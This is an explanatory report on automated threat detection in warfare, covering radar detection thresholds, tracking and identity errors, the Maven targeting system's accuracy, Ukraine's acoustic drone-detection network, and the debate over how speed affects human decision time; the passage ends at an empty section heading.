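# Automated threat detection on the battlefield and the time left for human decisions

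## Automated threat detection and the argument about speed

Automated threat detection is software that finds possible threats in sensor data and reports them to people or to weapons. The data may come from radar, video, microphones or satellites, and the report may be anything from a symbol on a ship's display to a list of buildings to bomb. The United States has relied on such software since at least the 1980s, when it fielded Aegis on warships and Patriot on land to shoot down aircraft and missiles. More recently, armed forces have added machine learning, in which engineers train software on examples instead of writing out its rules. They use it largely to search images and video for targets.

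Most of the argument about this software concerns time. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control, because AI shortens the time anyone has to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Six months earlier, Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, had described this speed-up as a benefit. He wrote that people will always make the final decision to shoot, but that work which once took hours or days now takes seconds.

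### From sensor to weapon

The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* divides an attack on a newly found target into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Soldiers call this sequence the "kill chain". Air defence crews follow much the same steps in a slightly different order when, for example, an unknown aircraft flies toward an air base.

The first step is detection. In a radar system, for example, software separates the echoes that probably come from an aircraft from those that come from rain, birds or hills. A false alarm is an alert with no threat behind it. Two employees of Scale AI, a company that sells AI to the military, gave an example in a fictional story for the Modern War Institute at West Point. Robot sentries in a wood have orders to report any human who approaches, and they alert the command post to a bear that has stood on its hind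 legs to reach some acorns. How many alerts are false depends on the quality of the detector and on the base rate, the share of real threats among all the objects that the system examines. In a wood with many animals and almost no soldiers, even a good detector will raise many false alarms.

One echo gives little more than a position. Software joins successive echoes into a track, a continuing record of one object's position, speed and assigned identity. If the track breaks, the crew may have to locate and identify the aircraft again.

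Identification is the judgement that an object is hostile, friendly, neutral or unknown. It is separate from noticing the object or recognising its type, since a crew can correctly recognise a fighter model and still not know whose aircraft it is. Identification friend or foe (IFF) helps by sending a coded radio query, which an aircraft's transponder answers. A correct reply confirms that the aircraft is friendly, but one that doesn't reply could be an enemy, a friend with a broken transponder or a civilian aircraft without the military equipment. Air Force planners also want to know the type of aircraft and, where possible, its intent. Intent is the hardest of these to determine from sensor data, and planners infer it from such things as the aircraft's course relative to their own forces.

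Someone then has to decide whether to attack. The Air Force calls this the "target" step, and it can take longer than any other. Staff check the rules of engagement, the law of war and the list of places they may not strike. They also estimate the harm to bystanders, match a weapon to the target and obtain approval. To engage the target, they confirm again that it is hostile and send the order to the weapon's operator. Afterwards they assess the result and decide whether to attack again.

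The decision window is the time between a usable alert and the last moment a decision can take effect. For the air base, the window closes when interceptors can no longer reach the aircraft before it releases its bombs. Every step from detection to approval has to fit inside that window.

### Written rules and learned models

Automated threat detection uses two quite different technologies. One is the expert system, a program that applies rules written by specialists. A rule might, for instance, classify a track as a missile if it falls steeply at very high speed. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) notes that Aegis and Patriot used expert systems and, in the right mode, could engage incoming aircraft and missiles automatically. When such a system makes a mistake, engineers can in principle find the rule or faulty input responsible.

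These systems can be partly automated. A U.S. Army manual for Patriot lists separate settings for engagement, which can be automatic or semiautomatic, and identification, which can be automatic or manual. A crew could therefore let the computer classify tracks while keeping the firing decision to itself. John Hawley, a psychologist who first worked with Patriot in the late 1970s, wrote in 2017 for CNAS, a Washington think tank, that the semiautomatic mode was only slightly more automated than the older Hawk system, whereas the automatic mode was a significant jump. In its *Counterair* doctrine, the U.S. Air Force urges "great caution" with automatic identification, to prevent attacks on friendly aircraft.

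Machine learning came into use for a different reason, the backlog of surveillance video. The Pentagon's AI chief, Stanley (2026), told a House committee that this was an ideal problem for AI because there was so much footage and watching it was repetitive and tiring. Engineers on a programme called Maven built models that scan the feeds and alert an analyst when an object of interest appears. A model learns what a truck looks like from many labelled pictures, not from a written description, and it may fail on pictures unlike those in its training set, sometimes while reporting high confidence.

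Maven has since grown into the Maven Smart System, a decision support system, which is software that recommends targets or actions and leaves the formal decision to a person. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe such systems as taking in all kinds of data (sensor reports, imagery, intelligence documents, even social media), correlating it, and producing what each user needs. An artillery officer might get a prioritized list of likely threats and a suggestion of which unit should fire. Combining sources in this way is called data fusion, and it can use written rules, learned models or both.

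The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) classifies weapons by the operator's role rather than by technical sophistication, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains. With a human in the loop, the system attacks only after a person approves. With a human on the loop, it acts unless a person stops it. With the human out of the loop, it selects and engages targets without further intervention once activated. Commanders can also grant authority in advance, which permits firing in all cases that meet stated conditions.

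The older technology can therefore run with looser human control. A Patriot battery in automatic mode follows written rules with a human on the loop, while a machine-learning system that proposes buildings for a staff to approve has a human in the loop. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* complains that people often mix up these categories, and the boundaries are now in dispute. The directive covers only weapon systems, but CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that fuses sensor feeds and selects targets is itself a weapon and that the rules should treat it as one. In June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days.

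### Three settings with different clocks

Defenders have seconds to minutes to respond to incoming weapons, and the attacker imposes this time pressure. The Department of Defense recognised the problem in the 2012 version of its directive, since superseded. That version allowed systems with a human on the loop to defend crewed bases and vehicles against attacks that were "time-critical" or numerous enough to saturate the defence, but it did not allow them to select people as targets.

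Selecting targets for attack allows much more time, from minutes to days. Air Force staffs normally plan strikes 72 to 96 hours ahead. For unexpected targets they use a faster procedure, which may have to finish within minutes, and they save time by carrying out steps simultaneously. Benitez (2017), in *It's About Time*, gives an example from the invasion of Iraq. At about 2 p.m. on 7 April 2003, a report placed Saddam Hussein in a Baghdad neighbourhood. A B-1 bomber changed course to strike at 2:48, and by 3 p.m. the strike had left a crater. It did not kill Saddam Hussein, whom American troops captured that December.

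Time pressure here is mostly chosen, because it comes from the pace a force sets for its own attacks. A commander who lets a fleeting target go usually loses only a chance to strike, though a missile launcher that escapes may fire the next day, and the Air Force tells its commanders to weigh that risk against the risks of haste. The pace is rising. In June, *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) described one effort to increase it. In April, the Pentagon approved a revised targeting doctrine that opens the way to more AI in designating targets, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed by *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026). Press accounts also credit the Maven Smart System with much of the tempo of the 2026 US campaign against Iran.

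The third setting is warning of nuclear attack. Satellites detect the heat of a launch, radars pick up the missiles later, and national leaders have minutes to judge whether the attack is real. The time pressure is imposed, as in air defence, but the decision is chiefly whether to retaliate, and nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch. A false alarm could do far more harm here than in any other setting.

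### The worry, step by step

Critics seldom set their argument out in full. Put together from its various statements, it runs like this:

1. Machines produce alerts and target suggestions faster than people can check them.
2. The time for checking each one therefore shrinks.
3. People who are short of time accept the output unchecked.
4. Some of the output is wrong in ways that a check would have caught.
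5. So speed turns machine errors into attacks.
6. The danger grows when both sides do it.

Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an interactive story that the monitoring group made with the AI Now Institute, connects the first five steps in a fictional strike. Algorithms flag twelve sites of unusual activity in a month. At one of them, a phone sends a message that software translates as "launching soon". The duty translator is away, so the analyst has to trust the software. Another program gives the phone's presumed owner a score of seven out of ten for membership of the enemy force, and seven is the threshold. The analyst has three minutes to review the evidence, gets through only part of it and confirms the score. Airwars says the technology in the story is in use today. Because the story is fictional, it can show how the premises fit together but not how often they hold.

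The analyst's behaviour is an example of automation bias, which means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, who favour wider use of decision support, list this among its risks. They also list a variant that seems especially likely in a busy headquarters, where staff stop cross-checking because they assume the system has already done it. The Air Force's targeting doctrine also acknowledges a risk that exists even without AI, which is that a compressed decision cycle leaves staff less time to coordinate and to think through details such as fuse settings and the direction of attack.

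Some of the premises assume more than they appear to. The "therefore" in premise 2 holds only if the force acts on as many suggestions as it can and does not add people to check them, but a headquarters could also let most of the suggestions lapse. Premise 3 is a claim about psychology, and people sometimes err the other way, rejecting a machine's advice when following it would give better results. This is called algorithm aversion. Premise 4 contains two claims, that the machine errs and that a check would catch the error. Extra minutes will not help much if the check is only a longer look at the same blurred image, or if nobody at the headquarters has the missing fact.

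Premise 6 concerns whole crises rather than single attacks. Mackiewicz (2026) warns in *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations* that without disciplined oversight, these systems may accelerate crises and leave fewer opportunities to de-escalate. The idea is that when one side acts faster, the other has less time to decide, so neither can slow down alone without feeling exposed.

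### The case for speed

Defenders of the technology start from the same time limit but conclude that automated detection gives people longer to decide. An incoming missile sets a fixed deadline, so if software detects it sooner, the commander has more time to think. On this view, premise 2 is backwards, at least for defence, because slow detection leaves people no time to check.

In target selection, the argument is about labour. Joseph Votel, a retired general who led US Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that his forces had often left information unused because they had too few analysts to process it. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that in 2022, 20 people in the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System to do the targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in the Iraq war of 2003. Much of the old work consisted of moving data between spreadsheets and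 slides, which introduced errors. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect that software could free people from such chores for tasks that require judgement, and they point out that keeping all the data in one system should make double-checking easier.

Defenders would also change the comparison in premise 4, judging a machine's errors against those of the people who would otherwise do the job. Stanley testified that advanced AI can sift large datasets faster, and often more accurately, than any analyst alone. Slow, heavily staffed procedures did not prevent NATO from bombing the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 or the United States from striking a hospital in Kunduz in 2015. The US government argued in a 2018 white paper that automated identification and tracking can let weapons hit military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians.

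Finally, speed matters because there is an enemy who is also making decisions. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), calls for serious policy attention to autonomous weapons, but even it grants that a force gains an advantage if it can observe, decide and act faster than its adversary. A commander who waits for certainty may lose the people the delay was meant to protect.

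The two sides disagree about how the saved time will be used more than about what the software can do. A staff that finds a target an hour sooner can use the hour to check that target or to find the next one. Supporters of the software tend to assume the staff will check, while critics tend to assume it will look for more targets. The commander who sets the pace largely makes that choice in target selection, but in air defence the attacker leaves little choice to anyone.

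## How sensor data becomes a threat alert

### From radar echo to ranked threat

A radar sends out pulses of radio energy and measures the echoes. The delay of an echo gives the distance to the object that reflected it, and the direction of the antenna gives the bearing. Software sorts the returning energy into cells, each covering a short stretch of distance, and reports an object in any cell that contains enough energy.

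A fixed cut-off would work badly because the background keeps changing. A setting that suits a calm sea would flood the display with false alarms in a storm. Radar software therefore commonly compares each cell with its neighbours, a method called constant false alarm rate detection (CFAR). *Direction of Arrival Estimation with Virtual Antenna Array* (2025) gives the formula for a popular version:

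threshold = *a* × average power in the neighbouring cells, where *a* = *M* × (*P*^(−1/*M*) − 1)

*M* is the number of neighbouring cells in the average. *P* is the probability, chosen by the engineers, that noise alone will raise an alarm in any one cell. With 56 neighbouring cells and a *P* of one in a thousand, *a* is about 7.4, so the software reports any cell with more than 7.4 times the average power around it. With a *P* of one in a million, *a* is about 15.7. An echo ten times stronger than its surroundings would be reported at the looser setting but not at the stricter one. But a radar that tests a million cells per sweep will produce about 1,000 false alarms each sweep at the looser setting, compared with about one at the stricter setting.

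The false-alarm rate stays constant only while the noise fits the formula's assumptions. Waves produce sharp spikes that ordinary noise does not, so engineers have written versions of CFAR for the sea. Drones flying close together cause a different problem, because each one's echo can raise the average against which the software compares the others. *Detecting radar targets swarms in range profiles* (2026) tested a neural network on this deliberately hard case, using the same false-alarm limit for the network and CFAR, one in a thousand. Trained on a basic set of examples, the network did worse than CFAR. It did clearly better after training on more varied examples, including some with no targets, but it still performed poorly on weak, distorted echoes.

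Some false alarms always get through, and one echo does not show where an object is going. Software called a tracker deals with both problems by joining echoes from several sweeps into tracks. On each sweep, it predicts where each known object should be, draws a zone called a gate around that point and searches the gate for a new echo. If it finds one, it places the object between the predicted and measured positions, closer to whichever has the smaller expected error. An echo outside every gate starts a tentative track, which the operator does not yet see. A typical rule confirms the track once three out of five sweeps have produced an echo inside its gate.

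This rule is very effective against random noise. Suppose a gate covers ten cells, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alarm. Noise will produce a false echo in the gate on about 1% of sweeps, and the chance that it does so on at least two of the next four sweeps is about one in 1,700. But the rule also delays the confirmation of real aircraft. A radar that turns once every four seconds needs at least eight seconds after the first echo to confirm an aircraft, and 16 if it misses the aircraft on two sweeps. A faster computer would not shorten that wait, although a radar that steers its beam electronically can look again sooner.

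The software must then rank the confirmed tracks by threat. *Air Threat Assessment* (Liebhaber and Feher, 2002) bases its ranking rules on studies of US Navy personnel who had worked in Aegis control rooms. They drew on 18 cues but usually used 6 to 13 for any one aircraft. Six cues carried the most weight: where the aircraft came from, its IFF reply, intelligence reports, its altitude, its distance from an airlane and its radar emissions. Each cue's value raises or lowers the threat rating. Near a coast, for example, a speed of 250 knots adds 0.2 to the rating, while 500 knots adds 1.8.

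Liebhaber and Feher's program produced ratings that correlated at 0.71 with those of 17 experienced personnel, which was within the range of disagreement among the experts. The program can therefore imitate expert judgement, but the experts could be wrong. They formed an early idea of the type of aircraft, and the researchers found no evidence that they switched to another when the data conflicted with it. Instead, the experts often found an explanation for the conflicting data.

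Other designs use rules worded almost like sentences. *Modeling Intelligent Decision Making Command And Control Agents* (2019) gives a "High" threat rating to an aircraft that is close, fast, low, very lethal and on a strike mission, with a high angle of attack. Covering every combination of inputs would take 1,215 rules, so the designers write a smaller set and the software interpolates the rest. One of the inputs is the aircraft's intent, which a person or another program has to estimate first.

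### From image to labelled box

For video, a trained detector draws boxes around the objects it finds in a frame and gives each one a label and a confidence score. It might mark three trucks in one frame, with scores of 0.91, 0.55 and 0.32. If the operators have set the cut-off at 0.5, they see two trucks. Lowering the cut-off to 0.3 would show them the third, but also more rocks and sheds mistaken for trucks.

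This is the same compromise as in radar, but with less protection against a changing background. A CFAR threshold rises automatically with the noise, while the cut-off on an image detector usually stays where someone set it, so the number of false alarms can change when the drone flies from farmland to a town.

The detector can apply only the labels its designers gave it, and some of those labels involve a judgement that an image cannot support. In Airwars' fictional strike, software classifies four people loading a truck as "military-aged males" from their size and gait. Even if the label is correct, it does not show that they belong to an armed force.

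To follow an object through a video, software has to link the boxes from one frame to the next. *The detection and rectification for identity-switch based on unfalsified control* (2023) describes a common approach, which gives every possible pairing of an existing track and a new box a mismatch score:

mismatch = α × difference in position + (1 − α) × difference in appearance

The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much position counts relative to appearance. In one of the paper's examples, a new box has a mismatch of 0.03 with one track and 0.18 with another. Both are under the limit of 0.2, so the software keeps the match with the lower mismatch and discards the other. When two similar trucks pass each other, each may fit both tracks about equally well in position and appearance, and the software may continue each track with the wrong truck.

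Satellite pictures taken hours apart rarely allow this kind of linking, so software often searches them for changes instead, such as new vehicles outside a disused building. Some satellites use radar to make images. According to the review *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), detection in these images began with statistical methods, mainly CFAR, and has since moved towards trained models.

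### Fusion and mistaken identity

A ship, a patrol aircraft and a ground battery may all be tracking the same jet. They share their tracks over data links, and software on each platform tries to build a single picture from them. *On BMD Target Tracking* (2014), a paper on missile defence, divides this into two steps. The software first decides whether two tracks belong to the same object, and if so, it then combines them. The tracks seldom line up exactly, partly because one is older. A jet flying at 250 metres per second covers 2.5 kilometres in ten seconds, so the software has to move a ten-second-old report forward to where the jet should be now. If the jet has turned since the report, that estimate will be wrong.

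When a system fails to match two tracks of the same aircraft, the display shows that aircraft twice. This is one of the most common symptoms of poorly connected weapons, according to *Navy Interoperability*, an account of work by CNA, a US research organisation that has studied the problem since the 1980s. Crews may also see different identities for the same aircraft without knowing that their displays differ. CNA reports that over three decades such failures often made friendly aircraft appear hostile and hostile ones appear friendly, sometimes in combat.

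Duplicate tracks remain a problem in recent research. *Multi-UAV Tracking Evaluation Using 5G Uplink Signals* (2026) simulated tracking several drones using mobile-phone signals. The software detected the drones far more often than it tracked them, and it often assigned two identifiers to one drone at the same time. A more careful matching method, which weighed each detection against all the nearby tracks, did not close the gap between detection and tracking in the main test layout. The way the software started new tracks was a bigger problem than how it matched detections to them.

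A wrong match can do more harm than a missing one, because it can give one object another's identity. *Multiple-Target Tracking and Identity Management with Application to Aircraft Tracking* (Hwang, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2007) explains that when two aircraft fly close together, an echo from one can fall inside the gate of the other. The tracker may then swap them, so that each track continues with the wrong aircraft. If an operator identified track 1 as an airliner before the swap, the "airliner" label stays on track 1 even though it now follows the other aircraft.

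Their remedy is to store a probability for each identity instead of a fixed label. Suppose an airliner and a fighter pass so close that there is a 30% chance the tracking system swaps them. The track marked "airliner" then has only a 70% probability of being the airliner. After another such pass, the probability falls to 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58%. New evidence can resolve the uncertainty. For example, if a transponder reply shows that one track is the airliner, the other must be the fighter. If a display shows only the original label, the person deciding whether to shoot cannot see how uncertain the identification is.

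The US military has tried to measure such faults. The SIAP System Engineering Task Force's *Single Integrated Air Picture (SIAP) Attributes Version 2.0* (2003) defined eight measures of a shared air picture, three of which concern identity. Timeliness is not a separate measure because the task force reasoned that a picture could not be complete, clear and accurate unless its data arrived in time.

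### Ukraine's listening network

Ukraine uses sound to carry out this whole process nationwide. Hills and the curve of the Earth can hide low-flying drones and cruise missiles from radar, but their engines are loud. Two related systems, Zvook and Sky Fortress, detect that noise. *Mobility Matters* (Davis, 2024), an article in a US Army journal, treats Sky Fortress as a new name for the earlier Zvook project. UNITED24 Media's *Sky Fortress*, which draws on an interview with one of the system's engineers, instead describes two networks that now operate separately.

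Sky Fortress is much larger than Zvook. It had almost 10,000 sensors in July 2024, according to Defense One's *Ukraine's cheap sensors are helping troops fight off waves of Russian drones* (2024), and about 14,000 a year later, when UNITED24 Media reported that NATO had committed money for 15,000 newer ones. Zvook covers about 5% of the country, near the Russian border, with roughly 270 stations, according to Online.UA's *Ukraine has adopted a new strategy to protect the sky*. Each Sky Fortress sensor costs between $400 and $1,000. A radar that can detect a smallish drone five kilometres away can cost $500,000, according to the news site Charter97.

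A curved dish about the size of a satellite-television dish focuses sound on a microphone, which engineers usually mount on a mobile-phone tower. The first Sky Fortress units used ordinary Android phones as their computers. A machine-learning model, trained on a large collection of human-labelled sounds, decides whether the noise comes from a threat. Early versions recognised a hostile target only half the time, Davis writes, and the developers improved them over several rounds of training. According to *What is an acoustic drone detection system?* (2025), from the US defence information centre DSIAC, each sensor then sends its location and the time of the sound to a server, which compares reports from several sensors to calculate where the drone is. The whole process depends on a working mobile-phone network.

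Zvook's alerts reach Delta, the Ukrainian army's battlefield software, in less than 12 seconds, according to Militarnyi's *NATO Shows Interest in Ukrainian Acoustic Detection Networks for Air Defense*, which relays a report in The Economist. Users also get a nine-second recording so that they can check the alert by ear. Zvook can hear a drone at up to five kilometres, and at that distance the sound itself takes longer to arrive than the software takes to raise the alert:

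| Step | Time for a drone five kilometres away |
|---|---|
| Sound travels to the microphone | about 15 seconds |
| Alert reaches Delta | less than 12 seconds |
| A person plays the recording | 9 seconds |
| A gun crew drives into position | depends on distance and roads |

A drone flying at 180 kilometres per hour covers less than two kilometres during the first three steps. Zvook can detect the sound of a cruise missile from seven kilometres away, but a missile flying at 800 kilometres per hour will be roughly overhead by the time the alert appears. The warning then mainly helps people farther along the missile's route, which is one reason to place sensors near the border.

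The sergeant who runs Zvook put its false alarm rate at about 1.6%. Davis gives a rate of zero for the Sky Fortress model, probably from a test on recorded sounds rather than use in the field. Ukrainian crews often switch on a radar only after an acoustic alert, so that it reveals its position for less time. UNITED24 Media reports that 20% of the targets entering Ukrainian airspace are tracked by sound alone. Other sensors help track the rest, and the network combines its acoustic data with radar data before sending it to the gun crews' tablets.

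People do the remaining work. Operators in a control centre direct several crews towards the drone's expected path. The crews drive there in pickup trucks, search the sky with spotlights or thermal sights, and fire machine guns, some of them designed before the First World War. In one large attack, Ukrainian forces brought down 80 of 84 drones with the network's help. The gunners and other defences also contributed to that result, and one successful night is weak evidence of the average interception rate.

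Militarnyi's *Lithuania Deploys Ukrainian SkyFortress Acoustic Drone Detection System* (2026) reports that Lithuania began installing a pilot version of Sky Fortress in October 2026. Identification may be harder there, because a drone's engine sound does not show who launched it. *A closer look at Lithuania's Sky Fortress acoustic drone detector system* (2026) notes that Ukrainian drones have reportedly strayed into Lithuanian airspace after Russian jamming.

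### Three kinds of speed

People who call these systems "faster" may mean that they have lower latency (the time taken to process one item), higher throughput (the number of items handled in an hour), or greater endurance (the ability to continue without losing attention). Software does not have the same advantage in all three.

Automated detection saves little time when a single object is in plain view, because people also react quickly. In *Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality* (2022), 40 US soldiers wore virtual-reality headsets and guarded a simulated checkpoint. They had to judge from an approaching soldier's camouflage whether he was a friend or an enemy, and to report civilians who appeared in nearby windows. On average, they looked at a civilian 0.85 seconds after he appeared and pressed the button to report him after 1.33 seconds.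 A detector that keeps up with video at 30 frames per second has to process each frame in about 0.03 seconds, so it could save an attentive soldier about a second.

The experiment did not show even that saving. In two of the three rounds, the display highlighted the approaching soldier, as an aided target recognition system would. Participants noticed him no sooner than without highlighting, and they made as many mistakes about which side he was on. When the display drew a box around him, they let him come slightly closer before deciding, to 25 metres compared with 27.7 without highlighting. The researchers point out that he was easy to find because he could appear in only four places, and that the display also highlighted about a third of the civilians, which may have reduced participants' trust in it. Highlighting might help more when a soldier is searching a wide, cluttered landscape.

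When the camouflage was clear, participants misjudged 6.6% of the soldiers. When it was an almost even mixture of the two sides' patterns, they took longer to decide, waiting until the soldiers were 11 metres closer, but still misjudged half of them because the pattern did not contain enough information to show which side they were on.

Software has a large advantage in throughput. At 30 frames per second, a detector processes 108,000 frames in an hour. A person checking Zvook's nine-second recordings could play at most 400 in the same time. Armies in the world wars used acoustic mirrors with human listeners, but staffing 14,000 listening posts around the clock, with one listener each in eight-hour shifts, would take 42,000 people.

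Those listeners would also get tired, whereas software applies the same threshold at any hour, as long as it has power and a working network. The checkpoint experiment lasted only two hours, yet the researchers discarded 12% of the trials under a rule meant to remove the effects of technical problems and drowsiness. In the trials they kept, participants still failed to report one in eight of the civilians at the windows.

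Faster software does little to shorten delays elsewhere in the process. Suppose a satellite photographs a suspected launch site every six hours. If a launcher arrives at a random time, the next picture will be taken three hours later, on average. If an analyst needs ten minutes to examine that picture and software needs one second, automation cuts the average time to an alert from 190 minutes to about 180. A slow data link would add the same delay in both cases, making the ten-minute saving a smaller share of the total.

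Examining 10,000 images at ten minutes each would take analysts almost 1,700 hours. Software that takes one second per image could finish in under three hours, but if it flags just 1% of the images for a person to examine, the analysts still have nearly 17 hours of work.

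## How often machine detections are wrong

Whether those 17 hours are well spent depends on how many of the flagged images show a real threat. A detector's hit rate is the share of real threats that it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless objects that it flags. Both rates are needed to judge a detector, because software that flagged everything would have a perfect hit rate.

### Why a good detector can be mostly wrong

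Suppose a detector examines 10,000 objects on a quiet day, and 20 of them are real threats. It flags 95% of the threats and 1% of the harmless objects. That makes 19 true alerts (95% of 20) and about 100 false ones (1% of 9,980), so only about 16% of the alerts are correct. The share is this low because threats are rare, which neither detection rate reflects.

In a mass raid, 2,000 of the 10,000 objects might be threats. The same detector would then raise 1,900 true alerts and 80 false ones, so 96% of its alerts would be right. A crew that learns to trust the alerts during the raid will trust them far too much once threats are rare again.

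The arithmetic has a short form:

odds that an alert is right = odds before the alert × (hit rate ÷ false-alarm rate)

For this detector, the term in brackets is 95. On the quiet day, the odds that any one object is a threat start at 1 to 499, and an alert raises them to 95 to 499, or about 1 to 5. In the raid, they start at 1 to 4 and rise to 95 to 4, or about 24 to 1.

Operators can move the threshold, but a change that catches more threats also lets in more false alarms. With invented rates, the trade might look like this:

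| Threshold | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Correct alerts, quiet day | Correct alerts, mass raid | Threats missed in the raid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 80% | 0.1% | 16 of 26 (62%) | 1,600 of 1,608 (99.5%) | 400 |
| Middle | 95% | 1% | 19 of 119 (16%) | 1,900 of 1,980 (96%) | 100 |
| Loose | 99% | 5% | 20 of 519 (4%) | 1,980 of 2,380 (83%) | 20 |

On the quiet day, the detector finds four more threats when switched from strict to loose, but it also raises almost 500 more false alarms. In the raid, it finds 380 more threats and raises about 390 more false alarms, a trade-off that a defender with plenty of ammunition might accept.

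American planners apply similar reasoning to a possible war in the western Pacific, according to *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026). Manson is a Bloomberg reporter, and much of what the public knows about the programme's errors comes from her book *Project Maven* (2026). The planners reason that once a force has declared part of the sea a war zone and commercial ships have had time to leave, almost everything still there will be hostile. A detector too unreliable for a city might then be good enough. The argument fails if fishing boats stay behind, and the force still has to keep track of its own ships.

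### What the published figures measure

Published figures seldom include both rates. They usually give a single "accuracy" figure, which may mean the share of real objects that the software identifies correctly or the share of its detections that are correct. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that a model identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy in the Middle East, a week after Maven's combat trials began. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, reports that more than half of Maven's early detections in Somalia were wrong.

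The places differed, but a single detector could produce both numbers. A detector that finds 80 of 100 vehicles and also marks 90 rocks and bushes as vehicles has found 80% of the vehicles, but 53% of its detections are wrong.

Accuracy also changes from place to place. Another review of the book, *Point, click, destroy* (2026), reports that models with a 70% success rate in Afghanistan fell to 30% in the Philippines. Manson told The Wire China that scores in Ukraine dropped to between 10% and 30%, and started to recover after contractors retrained the models on images of the Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv. Maven still made ten incorrect detections per square kilometre long after it arrived in Ukraine, according to *Point, click, destroy*. At that rate, 25 square kilometres would contain 250 incorrect detections, nearly as many as the 267 possible targets the XVIII Airborne Corps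 used Maven to pass to Ukraine on its busiest day.

In the best-known comparison of Maven with human analysts, Maven was about 60% accurate overall and the analysts were 84% accurate, according to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Air Force Times repeated in 2026. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. The analysts worked with the XVIII Airborne Corps, according to *Maven, a System That Analyzes Satellite Data to Identify Targets*, so the 84% figure covers only one group in one set of tests. Maven's developers had struggled to make such comparisons because they had no baseline for human performance, Manson told The Wire China.

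Those scores are now old, and newer accounts report progress without giving a comparable number. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that performance has improved dramatically since exercises in 2023 and 2024, but this refers to the whole platform, including how few staff it needs, and the paper gives no score for recognition. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs part of the programme, has set formal criteria for the accuracy and reliability of its models. By 2025 it had accredited two, according to MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says*. Manson was less favourable in 2026, saying that even after an enormous effort to collect pictures of Chinese ships, accuracy was "not where anyone would want it to be".

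The Maven Smart System had about 20,000 users in May 2025 and more than 100,000 by September 2026, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). The models they use may well be better than those of 2024, but outsiders cannot check how much better.

Laboratory scores are much higher. Inkstick's *Deep Dive* describes a model that correctly classified 98.83% of 1,550 test pictures, which works out at 18 mistakes. Every picture showed a tank, a self-propelled gun, a transport aeroplane or one of two kinds of helicopter, so the test measured how well the model could tell those five things apart. A model with only those five labels would have to label a tractor as one of them. The test pictures also came from the same collection as the training pictures, so the model was never tested on an unfamiliar landscape.

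A related weakness of standard test sets is that they lean towards pictures people recognise quickly, according to MIT's *Image recognition accuracy*. Researchers at MIT measured the difficulty of pictures in more than 200,000 trials, showing people each picture for between 17 milliseconds and 10 seconds and asking them to pick the object shown from 50 options. Larger models improved a good deal on the easy pictures but less on the hard ones. The models in that study are now old, but a high score on easy pictures is still weak evidence that a model will recognise a half-hidden vehicle in fog.

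All of these figures are for learned models that recognise objects in images, so they are weak evidence about rule-based systems such as Aegis and Patriot. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) argues that a criticism of one kind of military AI often does not apply to another. It also complains that journalists tend to repeat vendors' marketing without scrutinising it.

### Where the errors come from

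A machine-learning model performs worst in conditions missing from its training data. Most of Maven's early footage came from the Middle East, where people stood out against dusty yellow ground, but in the Philippines people walked in front of thick green jungle. In Ukraine, the models failed to recognise objects in snow. They also could not tell intact tanks from those with their turrets blown off, so they were useless for judging whether a strike had worked.

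Retraining can fix such problems once engineers know about them, but it takes time and labelled pictures, and one model may need 10,000 of them. Maven first relied on volunteers from the armed services to label its footage, and their work was inconsistent. The geospatial agency now has a $700 million contract for labelling alone. Manson points out that the delay in retraining matters most in the opening days of a war, when commanders most want speed and engineers have had no chance to adapt the models.

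According to Airwars, weather can also abruptly change the landscape in the deserts of western Iraq, which reduces Maven's accuracy there. On a drone boat with only one camera, a splash of spray on the lens can interrupt tracking.

Camouflage mainly causes systems to miss targets. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets at the front because the rest are hidden. He expects it to work better in large offensives, where vehicles are in the open. The figure is one developer's estimate, but he sells such systems and has little reason to understate their abilities.

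Decoys cause false alarms even when detection software does what it was trained to do, because an inflatable rocket launcher looks like a real one. Airwars lists decoys among the things that hinder Maven but gives no rate. If an army sets out ten convincing decoys for every real launcher, only one in 11 alerts will point to a real threat, even if the detector never mistakes a shape.

An opponent can also alter an object's appearance, or the image itself, to mislead the software. Learned models rely on patterns that may mean nothing to a person, so a change that hardly affects a human viewer's judgment can make a model miss an object or mislabel it. Test scores on ordinary pictures are therefore a weaker guide to how a model will perform in war, where an opponent may be trying to cause mistakes.

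Some errors begin outside the detector. A database may still list a building as military years after its use has changed, as Air Force Times reports in connection with the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026. Equipment that uses no machine learning can also supply bad coordinates. Manson says in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026) that a missile hit US troops in Afghanistan in 2001 after the battery ran out in the device they used to call in the strike. When the device came back on, it had replaced the enemy's coordinates with its own.

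### When a confidence score misleads

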